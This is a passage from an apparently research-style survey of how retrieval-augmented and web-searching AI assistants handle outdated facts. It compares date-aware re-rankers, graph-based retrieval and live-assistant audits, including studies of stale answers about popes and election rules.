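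Suppose someone asks the institute's system in June 2026 who the director is. The similarities are the same as before, and the canteen's opening hours changed a month earlier.

| Chunk | Age in years | Cosine | Decay, h = 1 year | Decay, h = 3 years | Added date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 press release (C) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2023 annual report (B) | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
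| 2021 press release (B) | 5 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Canteen opening hours | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

With h at one year, both documents that name B drop out, but the canteen page moves above C's release. With h at three years, C's release ranks first by a wide margin, but that margin won't last. By June 2030 the release will be five years old and its score will have dropped to 0.14, although C may well still be director.

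The same effect probably explains why HoH lost so many current pages under the decay. The old version of a page in HoH is often only a month older than the new one. A decay steep enough to separate them also lowers the rank of correct pages that nobody has edited since the summer, so fresh but irrelevant pages can rank above them.

The added date score reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Each question came with one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 points in law and medicine for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the rate fell from 70 to 61 per cent. In a simpler trial, choosing the most recent document cut GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none, but that trial relied on perfect date labels, which few archives have. When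 the documents had no dates, the re-ranker's effect ranged from four points better to one point worse. When the dates were wrong, it never selected the current document in any field.

Most re-rankers don't consider dates unless they are designed to. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about facts that had changed since 2020. Each question came with 51 timestamped passages from Wikipedia's revision history, only one of which gave the current answer. The main score averages the inverse of the right passage's rank, as a percentage, so it is 100 if that passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

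The 19 re-rankers scored between 24 and 66. GPT-4o, used as a re-ranker, put the right passage among the first five 99 per cent of the time but scored only about 50, which suggests that it usually ranked that passage second. Between 84 and 98 per cent of the passages that the re-rankers placed above the right one were outdated. That share would be high even without a preference for old text if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, but An and colleagues don't say how many were.

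They then tried to improve one of the best re-rankers, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, and checked whether this harmed its results on questions whose answers don't change.

| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B as it is | 62 | 61 |
| TempRALM, a date-aware method | 78 | 40 |
| MRAG, a date-aware method | 78 | 59 |
| Reworded instruction, favouring changing facts | 79 | 59 |
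| Reworded instruction, balanced | 78 | 61 |

TempRALM gained 16 points on changing facts but lost 21 on other facts. An automated search for better wordings of the re-ranker's instruction found one that gave nearly the same gain with no loss. This is encouraging for operators whose re-ranker is a language model, because changing its instruction requires no retraining.

MRAG's good result did not carry over to HoH. With the better of two embedding models, it cut the share of questions with an old passage in the top five from 55 to 6 per cent, but the share with a current passage also fell, from 73 to 32 per cent. Part of the difference may be that in FRESCO the right passage is always among the 51 candidates, whereas in HoH the method first has to find it in a large collection.

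*When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports similar trouble with small models run on local machines. Sorting everything by date could push relevant statements down the list, and a re-ranker instructed to favour recent statements could still pick the wrong value.

Even always preferring the newest document would be the wrong rule for much of the web. Hu and colleagues checked the dates in HoH and a similar test, LongSeal, and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a system that always took the newest document would do very well on both. They built their own test with three more kinds of misleading page. The first is recent but answers a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the world. The other two come from unreliable sites, which either republish an old claim under a new date or make up a claim. Hu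 and colleagues conclude that tests filled mostly with outdated pages considerably understate the difficulty.

### Dates and end dates

*Stale-Document Poisoning* also reports an experiment on 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. The model received the same old document twice, with the same question and the same two answers to choose from. The only difference was the date on which the question was supposedly asked, which was either before or after the old advice was superseded.

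The researchers calculated the applicability gap, the share of old answers on the valid date minus the share on the later date. A model that always switches answers when the date changes scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, they added the date the advice stopped applying to the prompt, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
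|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

It is partly reasonable that the models do poorly when given only dates. Suppose the prompt contains B's 2021 release and the question is dated 2026. Directors often serve for five years, so the gap between the dates doesn't show that anyone has replaced B. The model can answer correctly only if it learned of C in training and uses that knowledge instead of the document. Once the prompt states that B's term ended on 1 September 2025, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models do almost perfectly and the small ones do not.

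Experiments on the internal states of the two large models support this reading. For up to 20 questions on which a model switched correctly, the researchers used Hossain and colleagues' patching method to copy the hidden state at the question date from the prompt with the earlier date into the prompt with the later one. This shifted the model's preference back towards the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. (A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) The same swap at the document's own date shifted the preference by 0.04 logits or less. The parts of the network that carried the effect also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a limit. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare values, and they can't apply it without an end date.

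This favours storing validity intervals, as temporal graphs do, if the system also puts the end date into the prompt. An operator without a graph could add a line such as "superseded on 1 September 2025" to B's press release when C's arrives, but a person or program would still have to notice that the two documents concern the same post. The evidence is limited to 50 items, with two answers to choose from, and four open models from 2024.

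### Rules that amend one another

Laws and regulations often state what they replace and from when, so they should be a favourable case for retrieval. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine recent models with 3,050 questions about 644 customs instruments that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. A later order may change a duty rate from a stated day, but the earlier rate remains the right answer for the period before that day. Gemini wrote the questions, and two customs experts checked them and corrected or replaced the faulty ones.

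Each model answered from its weights, then with up to ten clauses that a similarity search found, and finally with the full documents that contain the answer. The table gives the highest percentage of correct answers among the nine models in each case.

| Task | From weights | With retrieved clauses | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named order | 42 | 94 | 88 |
| Give the rule in force on a certain date | 46 | 67 | 75 |
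| Give the rule in force some time after a date | 12 | 48 | 68 |
| Put the changes in order | 27 | 31 | 67 |
| Answer despite a wrong version in the prompt | 8 | 25 | 28 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 35 | 58 | 68 |

Retrieval worked very well when one clause held the answer. Its best score was higher than the score with the full documents, probably because the clauses are short and some of the documents run to more than 100 pages. Retrieval worked less well when the model had to choose between versions, and it barely helped the model put the changes in order. A similarity search isn't designed to return every amendment in a series, and the order of events is unclear if one is missing. Sobhani and colleagues' search did not rank by date, so one that did might do better. But even with the full documents, the model failed to answer a quarter of the questions about a certain date or got them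 wrong.

The fifth task is closest to stale-document poisoning. The prompt opens with a confident statement based on the wrong version of a rule, which the model has to ignore. In the retrieval runs, the correct clauses appeared above this statement, but no model got more than 25 per cent right. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that a fluent false premise can override the official text in the same prompt.

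The low scores may exaggerate the problem. There are only 116 such questions, and the marking is strict. When the reference answer contains a date, a reply that gives the right rule but omits the date scores nothing, so some failures may be incomplete answers rather than stale ones. The researchers also did not ask the same questions without the false statement, so it is unclear how much of the failure that statement caused. The task is also hard for other reasons, since the orders mix Bengali and English and give dates in two calendars.

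The nine models include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difficulty isn't confined to the small open models that most of the other experiments used. Hu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often went wrong after retrieving the right page, mostly because other pages contradicted it. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models used a stated end date far better than small ones, so the newest models may do well with a clearly labelled archive.

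## Does a graph answer questions about current facts better than plain retrieval?

Old and current documents confuse a model that receives them as separate passages. A graph might help by linking every claim about the institute to one node. The developers of the graph systems ran most of the tests that support this idea. Three other teams have compared these systems with plain retrieval under the same settings, but none used documents that change, so their results are only indirect evidence about current facts. They measured how well each method finds a single fact, follows a chain of facts or orders events, and how often the model declines to answer when the documents don't contain the answer.

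### Single facts and chains of facts

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) tested seven methods with the same chunk size (256 tokens), embedding model and answering model (Llama 3.1 8B). (Haoyu Han, the first author, is not the Han who led the work on TG-RAG.) GPT-4o mini built the graphs. The methods included plain retrieval, Microsoft GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2 and RAPTOR, which groups similar chunks, summarizes each group and then groups the summaries, without extracting entities. The paper also tested a simple knowledge graph that returns extracted facts, either alone or with their source text.

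The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Most questions in Natural Questions ask for a single fact, and each of the 1,000 questions from HotpotQA requires linking two facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 61.3 |
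| Extracted facts with source text | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| Extracted facts alone | 34.3 | 25.0 |

Plain retrieval did best on questions about a single fact, such as "Who directs the institute?" HippoRAG 2 led it by three points on questions that require connecting facts, such as "Where did the institute's director study?" The HippoRAG 2 paper had also reported a small lead over plain retrieval on Natural Questions, but in this comparison HippoRAG 2 trailed by almost four points. Adding a re-ranker or letting the model search repeatedly raised most scores, but plain retrieval remained ahead on single facts.

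On questions about small details in English novels, GraphRAG's global search answered 31 per cent correctly, compared with 47 per cent for its local search and 55 per cent for plain retrieval. Global search scored lower than local search because community reports leave out detail.

The simple graph did badly for a different reason. Only about 65.5 per cent of the answers to Natural Questions, and 65.8 per cent of those to HotpotQA, appeared among the entities that GPT-4o mini had extracted. A system that reads only the graph can't retrieve the rest. For Natural Questions, the retrieved text contained the right answer 87 per cent of the time with plain retrieval, 32 per cent with extracted facts alone and 62 per cent with extracted facts and their source text. Extraction would probably be especially likely to miss a new director like C, whose name appears in only one press release. These coverage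 figures are for the simple graph, and Microsoft's extraction might do better or worse.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* that existing tests were too easy to show what a graph can do, since their "multi-hop" questions often need only two or three separate look-ups. Their own test, GraphRAG-Bench, uses novels written before the twentieth century and a set of medical guidelines. Its questions have four levels: fact retrieval, complex reasoning, summarising and creative writing. They used GPT-4o mini as the model, and their accuracy score combines similarity to a reference answer with factual agreement.

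| Method | Novels: facts | Novels: complex reasoning | Medicine: facts | Medicine: complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 58.8 | 41.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Plain retrieval with re-ranker | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| LazyGraphRAG | 51.7 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |

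On the novels, re-ranked plain retrieval beat Microsoft GraphRAG by almost 12 points on facts but lost to it by eight on complex reasoning. On the medical guidelines, Microsoft GraphRAG trailed plain retrieval on reasoning too, by more than ten points, although Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs excel at complex tasks. For the medical fact questions, it retrieved only 38 per cent of the evidence needed, against 88 per cent for re-ranked plain retrieval. HippoRAG 2, which returns original passages, was the only graph method to beat plain retrieval without re-ranking in all four columns, although the re-ranked version scored slightly higher on the novels' fact questions. LightRAG was within half a point of plain retrieval without re-ranking on facts and ahead of it on reasoning.

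How the questions were written may also help the graph systems. Xiang and colleagues turned the texts into a network of concepts and relations, then wrote the harder questions from chains in that network. A method that builds a similar network from the same text has an advantage that it might not have with ordinary users' questions.

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 graph methods on 11 question sets with Llama 3 8B, and also tested the model without any documents. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. MultiHop-RAG, in the last row, contains questions about news articles.

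| Question set | No documents | Plain retrieval | Microsoft local search | LightRAG | HippoRAG | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 28.6 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 41.2 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| HotpotQA | 35.5 | 50.8 | 33.1 | 35.6 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| MuSiQue | 1.8 | 17.2 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 24.1 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 49.0 | 50.6 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 56.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model did slightly worse with Microsoft's local search than with no documents, whereas Han and colleagues had found local search a little better than plain retrieval on questions from the same source. The two studies used different chunks, embeddings, numbers of results and scoring, so a lead of one or two points in either depends on the set-up.

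RAPTOR did best in every row, which suggests that summaries help even without entities and relations. But RAPTOR's summaries could go out of date, just as community reports do.

Zhou and colleagues then combined parts of existing systems. Their best design for multi-step questions still used the original text, selecting chunks of it and communities by similarity, and adding entities and relations. Its accuracy was 26.9 per cent on MuSiQue, against 24.1 for RAPTOR, and 59.7 per cent on MultiHop-RAG, against 56.1.

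### What the "temporal" questions measure

One result looks directly relevant to out-of-date answers. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions that each draw on two to four news articles, and one of its four question types is called temporal. Han and colleagues found that Microsoft's local search answered 50.6 per cent of the temporal questions correctly, compared with 30.7 per cent for plain retrieval.

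The questions are about the order of events, with answers such as "before" or "after". For the institute, one might be whether B's appointment came before the opening of a new laboratory. Both events have happened, so neither report replaces the other. A system can order them correctly and still name B as the current director.

The other types are inference, comparison and null questions. Inference questions ask the model to identify someone or something from several claims. Comparison questions mostly have yes-or-no answers. Null questions can't be answered from the articles, so the correct response is that the information is insufficient. The table lists the methods by their scores on null questions.

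| Method | Null | Temporal | Comparison | Inference | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts alone | 98.7 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 55.8 | 41.2 |
| Extracted facts with source text | 97.3 | 17.2 | 34.7 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 96.0 | 30.7 | 57.6 | 92.2 | 67.0 |
| RAPTOR | 90.0 | 45.3 | 55.3 | 91.9 | 68.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 85.7 | 49.9 | 58.4 | 91.5 | 70.3 |
| Microsoft local search | 80.1 | 50.6 | 60.6 | 86.9 | 69.0 |
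| Microsoft global search | 19.3 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 89.3 | 64.4 |

The methods' ranking on temporal questions is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on null questions. Guessing between "before" and "after" would be right about half the time, and no method did much better. Plain retrieval scored well below half, probably because the model often replied that it lacked information. If so, part of the graph's lead on temporal questions comes from the model answering more readily, which lowers its score on null questions. With global search, the model gave the right response to only one null question in five.

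This matters for current facts because an archive often lacks the latest change. If the institute's index contains nothing about who will succeed C, a model that answers anyway has to invent a name or repeat an old one.

Much of the remaining lead comes from how much text the model receives. By default, local search gave the model 9,770 tokens per question on MultiHop-RAG, while plain retrieval gave it 3,631. In a test with the larger Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers, Han and colleagues raised the number of chunks until plain retrieval supplied about as much text.

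| Method | Temporal | Null | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, ten chunks | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Plain retrieval, as much text as local search | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o mini | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o | 58.5 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

The extra text closed almost the whole gap between the methods overall and 18 of the 23 points on temporal questions, leaving the graph about five points ahead on event order. A graph built by the stronger GPT-4o did better still, though again with fewer correct refusals. Its advantage vanished when the smaller Llama wrote the answers (68.7 per cent, against 69.0 with the cheaper graph). Han and colleagues reported no plain retrieval run of matching length for the GPT-4o graph, so some of its lead may also come from longer text.

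They also tried combining the two methods. Of the questions, 13.6 per cent were answered correctly only by local search and 11.6 per cent only by plain retrieval. Having a model class each question as factual or reasoning, then sending it to one method accordingly, improved on the best single method by 1.1 per cent with the larger Llama. Giving the model the results of both methods improved on it by 6.4 per cent, although this again means more text. In an archive with old documents, using both sets of results could put a community report that names B next to a press release that names C, the kind of conflict that lowered accuracy in Ouyang and colleagues' tests.

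### A figure that the source does not report

Han's team did not test GraphRAG on questions "requiring real-time knowledge updates". Xiang and colleagues nevertheless credit them, in the introduction to GraphRAG-Bench, with finding that its accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on such questions. The figure is missing from the main tables of the second version of Han's paper and from the November 2026 revision. In that revision, Microsoft's graph does better on the only questions labelled temporal.

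One pair of numbers in the revision does give 16.6 per cent. On null questions, accuracy fell from 96.01 with plain retrieval to 80.07 with local search, and

(96.01 − 80.07) / 96.01 = 0.166

Xiang and colleagues may therefore have read "the articles contain no answer" as "the answer requires newer information". The match could also be a coincidence, since they don't explain how they got the figure. The other number they cite from the same paper, a 13.4 per cent loss on Natural Questions, is also hard to trace. In the revision, F1 falls by 1.8 points with local search (2.7 per cent of plain retrieval's score) and by 10.3 points with global search (15.9 per cent). Neither of the figures they cite can be used as evidence that graphs handle changed facts worse than plain retrieval.

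### Tokens and time per question

Graph systems also differ greatly in how much text the model must process for each answer. The table shows the average number of tokens per question in two of the studies. The broad questions in the last column are about themes across a whole collection of news articles.

| Method | Xiang: novels | Zhou: MultiHop-RAG | Zhou: broad news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
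| Plain retrieval | 879 | 3,623 | 1,680 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 | not tested | not tested |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 | 3,210 | 4,921 |
| Microsoft local search | 38,707 | 6,155 | not tested |
| LightRAG | 100,832 | 7,163 | 5,329 |
| Microsoft global search | 331,375 | not tested | 353,889 |

The text of GraphRAG-Bench gives up to 40,000 tokens for global search and about 10,000 for LightRAG, but its table gives different figures. For global search, the table is more credible, because Zhou and colleagues measured between 130,000 and 449,000 tokens on the four larger of their five collections. For LightRAG, they measured about 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, which is closer to the figure in the text.

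Global search took almost nine minutes per answer on the broad news questions because it reads through the community reports for every question, while plain retrieval took nine seconds. Zhou and colleagues cut global search to 54 seconds and 3,784 tokens by first discarding communities that didn't resemble the question and adding some original chunks. A model judging the answers rated this version's better in 68 per cent of comparisons.

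Local search doesn't need to go through the reports this way. In tests by Han and colleagues, it took 1,249 seconds to retrieve text for the MultiHop-RAG questions, compared with 1,724 seconds for plain retrieval. The simple knowledge graph took 14,434 seconds because it used a model to help select entities. Microsoft GraphRAG took much longer than plain retrieval to build its index, at 5,560 seconds compared with 135.

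HippoRAG 2 has the best record on token use. On the novels, it used about 15 per cent more tokens than plain retrieval and scored 12 points higher on complex reasoning. This is the strongest independent result in favour of a graph for an operator whose users ask questions like the one about the director's university.

### How a judge can favour graph answers

Some of the largest reported advantages for graphs come from comparisons in which a language model picks the better of two answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked broad questions about five document collections, GPT-4o preferred Microsoft's global search to plain retrieval overall in 56 to 81 per cent of comparisons. A model used as a judge in this way usually has no reference answer, and features other than quality can influence its choice.

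One of these is the order in which the answers appear. Han and colleagues had two judges compare answers from plain retrieval and Microsoft GraphRAG, once in each order. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that GraphRAG's answer won on questions about meetings.

| Graph method and criterion | Judge | Graph answer first | Graph answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97 | 12 | 54 |
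| Local search, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 44 | 12 | 28 |
| Global search, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 59 | 0 | 29 |
| Global search, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Global search, diversity | GPT-4o | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Global search, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 59 | 56 | 57 |

A study that always put the local-search answer first would have reported a win rate of 97 per cent, and one that always put it second would have reported 12. A simple model shows what averaging does. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first in a share b of comparisons, and otherwise prefers the graph's answer with probability g. The graph's win rates in first and second place are then

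f = b + (1 − b) · g and s = (1 − b) · g

so b = f − s, and the average of the two is b/2 + (1 − b) · g. In the first row of the table, b is 0.97 − 0.12 = 0.85, which means that the judge's choice depended on the answers in only 15 per cent of comparisons. Averaging removes the advantage of going first, but it also pulls the result towards 50 per cent. The 54 per cent in that row could easily pass for a near tie between two answers of similar quality, when in fact the judge hardly distinguished them by content.

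Repeating a comparison, as Edge and colleagues did five times, evens out random variation. It corrects for a preference for the answer in one position only if the order of the answers changes between repeats.

After averaging, plain retrieval clearly beat global search on comprehensiveness with both judges. Global search kept its lead on diversity, but with GPT-5.4 that lead shrank to 57 per cent on meetings and 54 per cent on short stories. Under the judge's instructions, diversity also includes suitability for "a wide, international audience", an odd requirement for a meeting summary. A win on diversity is weak evidence that the facts are right.

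Length may also bias the results, because a judge asked to choose the more comprehensive answer may favour the one with more in it. In Edge and colleagues' news test, the graph's answers contained about 30 per cent more factual claims than those of plain retrieval. If someone asks how the institute has changed, an answer that covers A, B and all their programmes may look more complete than a shorter one that correctly states that C has closed most of them. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for this, and the judged comparisons by Han and colleagues did not control answer length.

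Scoring against summaries written by people avoids the position effect and gives no automatic credit for extra claims. Han and colleagues scored answers this way with ROUGE-2 F1, which measures the overlap in two-word sequences between an answer and the human summary. Global search scored 5.5 on short stories and 3.2 on meetings, while plain retrieval scored 9.8 and 6.3. Their questions are mostly about particular people or events, which suits plain retrieval, whereas Edge and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues asked about whole collections. The findings therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the claim that graph answers are more comprehensive doesn't carry over to narrower questions, such as who holds a post.

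### Documents that stay the same

All three comparisons index a collection once and then ask questions about it. GraphRAG-Bench uses novels, which don't change, and medical guidelines, which do. But its copy of the guidelines stays fixed during the test, so no recommendation is replaced by a newer one. The reference answers to Natural Questions date from 2019, and Jiang and colleagues found that some have since gone out of date. A method that finds the outdated answer in old text still gets full marks.

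Zhou and colleagues list this as the first open problem in their field, writing that all existing graph-based methods assume a static collection. That is accurate about their own tests and the other two, but not about the software, since LightRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG can both add documents. TG-RAG's developers did add a year of earnings calls to their index and found that the graphs without dates performed about as well as plain retrieval. However, they were testing their own system, and they specified the period in their questions.

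A direct test would index the institute's archive as it stood before C's appointment, add the press release, and then ask two questions, one about the current director and one about the director's university. Each method would have to give the model the same amount of text. Answers that name C, name B, name both or decline would need to be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish a stale answer from a refusal. Successive editions of medical guidelines, which Guan and colleagues used to question models without retrieval, could provide many such cases.

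## Do assistants with live web search still give stale answers?

Most of the tests described so far gave models prepared documents or a search tool that the researchers had chosen. The public mostly uses products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can search the live web. Walters and colleagues measured large gains from search on recently changed facts. Sceptics say search has made stale answers rarer but harder to notice, because an outdated answer now comes with links. Stuff, a consumer technology magazine, calls search "a patch rather than a fix", because it helps only when the model uses it.

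Audits of the products could settle the question, but few of them count stale answers separately from other errors.

### News questions in 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of AI assistants. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion.

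The evaluators found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by inaccuracy at 20 and missing context at 14. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, because of its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of inaccuracy, from 18 to 22 per cent.

The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but don't give its share. The EBU's press release (2025) includes it, along with invented details, in the 20 per cent of answers with serious accuracy problems. That figure also covers misquotations and wrong numbers, so the share of answers with serious errors from outdated information is probably well below 20 per cent.

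The clearest examples concern the Pope. Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May three of the assistants still named Francis as Pope. ChatGPT cited an unrelated Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Gemini cited no page. Copilot cited a Wikipedia page about Francis and presented him as the current Pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death.

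ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. A month after Portugal's May 2025 elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results when asked who had won. The journalists had told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. This may have narrowed the searches, so the errors may be more or less common in ordinary use.

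The assistants did worse on fast-moving stories than on settled facts. Not counting sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Yle's analysts noticed that the assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account.

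The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between its two rounds, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 per cent. With only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the improvement in accuracy could be chance. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

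ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both now several generations old. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Election rules in 2026

A more recent audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), does count outdated answers separately. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models with web search switched on. For each of ten US states, they asked 15 practical questions about voting and five leading questions about disputed claims, all in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

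The researchers used official sources to write a full, correct answer to each practical question. Analysts then classed each reply as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or wrong for another reason. Outdated replies presented dates from an earlier election, or a law that had since changed, as current.

Of the 900 English replies to practical questions, 71 per cent were accurate and complete, 16 per cent incomplete, 6 per cent outdated and 6 per cent wrong for other reasons. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete replies (89 per cent), followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash (84). Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 per cent. In Spanish, the average share of accurate and complete replies fell to 55 per cent, and the combined share of outdated and wrong replies rose from 12 to 18 per cent.

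DeepSeek produced more than half of the outdated English replies, about 30 of the roughly 54 from all six models. That was 20 per cent of its 150 replies, compared with about 3 per cent for the other five models combined.

In 36 replies, DeepSeek also wrote as if the current election cycle were 2025. This may be partly because the researchers queried every model except Muse Spark through a programming interface, which doesn't necessarily include the instructions a company adds in its own app. Those instructions usually include the current date, so people who use DeepSeek's app may get fewer such answers. OpenAI also adds the date to requests made through its programming interface, which may have helped GPT-5.5.

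The most widespread stale answers concerned rules that had changed without much publicity.

| Question | Outdated answer | Correct answer in June 2026 | Models that gave the outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania: will voters hear about a mistake on a mail-in ballot? | A wrong or missing date on the envelope can void the ballot | A date error alone can't void it, after a 2025 court ruling | All six, in at least one language |
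| Arizona: how long do voters have to fix a signature problem? | Five business days after Election Day | Five calendar days, for the 2024–2026 elections | All except Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Minnesota: what does an absentee ballot application require? | A witness who is a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness, since 2024 | Several |
| Arizona: when is the primary? | 4 August | 21 July, after a change in early 2026 | Muse Spark |

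Someone could lose their vote because of these errors. Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday 3 November, so Arizona's five calendar days ended on Sunday 8 November. Five business days would have ended on Tuesday 10 November, two days too late.

Even if the average failure rate is 3 per cent, the rate on questions like these can be high, because a model can give a stale answer only where something has changed. If one question in ten concerned a changed rule, stale answers in 3 per cent of all replies would mean failure on 30 per cent of the questions about changed rules.

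Newer training data wouldn't necessarily have prevented the errors. GPT-5.5's training data runs to 1 December 2025, according to Stuff, more than three months after the Pennsylvania ruling. The model could have learned the new rule in training or found it by searching, but it still gave the old rule in at least one language.

The rates probably overstate the problem for the United States as a whole, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly for their recent changes in election law. They also asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

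### Audits that mostly measure other errors

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors over five months when it asked versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok about false claims circulating online. The models mistook AI-generated images for real ones and accepted footage attributed to the wrong event. These errors are serious, but they aren't stale answers, because the claims were never true.

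The charity repeated its questions after publishing its own fact checks. Some models corrected their answers, but two Gemini models didn't. Supporters of retrieval would expect answers to be corrected when a new page appears, as when the institute publishes C's press release. The Gemini results show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that every assistant will use it.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria, timeliness, covers whether an answer is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Many answers were reliable, but the assistants sometimes gave old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The same question can get a wrong answer one day and a right one the next, as happened with ChatGPT and the raid on Venezuela,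 so a single round of testing can miss an error or make it look permanent.

Other widely quoted figures don't separate stale answers from other errors. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A month later, de la Fuente and colleagues classed 12 per cent of the English replies in their study as outdated or wrong. The two teams asked different questions and defined errors differently, so the lower figure isn't evidence of improvement.

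NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests assistants on claims it knows to be false. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 leading assistants repeated such claims more than 28 per cent of the time. An earlier round found that the rate had doubled in a year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise partly to web access, which improved some answers but also exposed the models to false pages. Search can reduce stale answers while increasing false ones, and a single error rate would hide both changes.

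### Benchmarks of models that search

Benchmarks use fixed questions, which makes it easier to see why a model fails. *SEALQA*, by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, tests models on questions for which a web search returns noisy results. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably improve their answers, and noisy results easily misled two reasoning models, one from DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini. Hu and colleagues found that much of the noise in LongSeal, one part of the benchmark, comes from old pages. o3-mini dates from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

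A study of newer models gives reason to be cautious about high scores. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of complex questions that take several steps of browsing. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that the models mostly used the web to check answers they already had, and that their performance collapsed when a question went beyond their existing knowledge.

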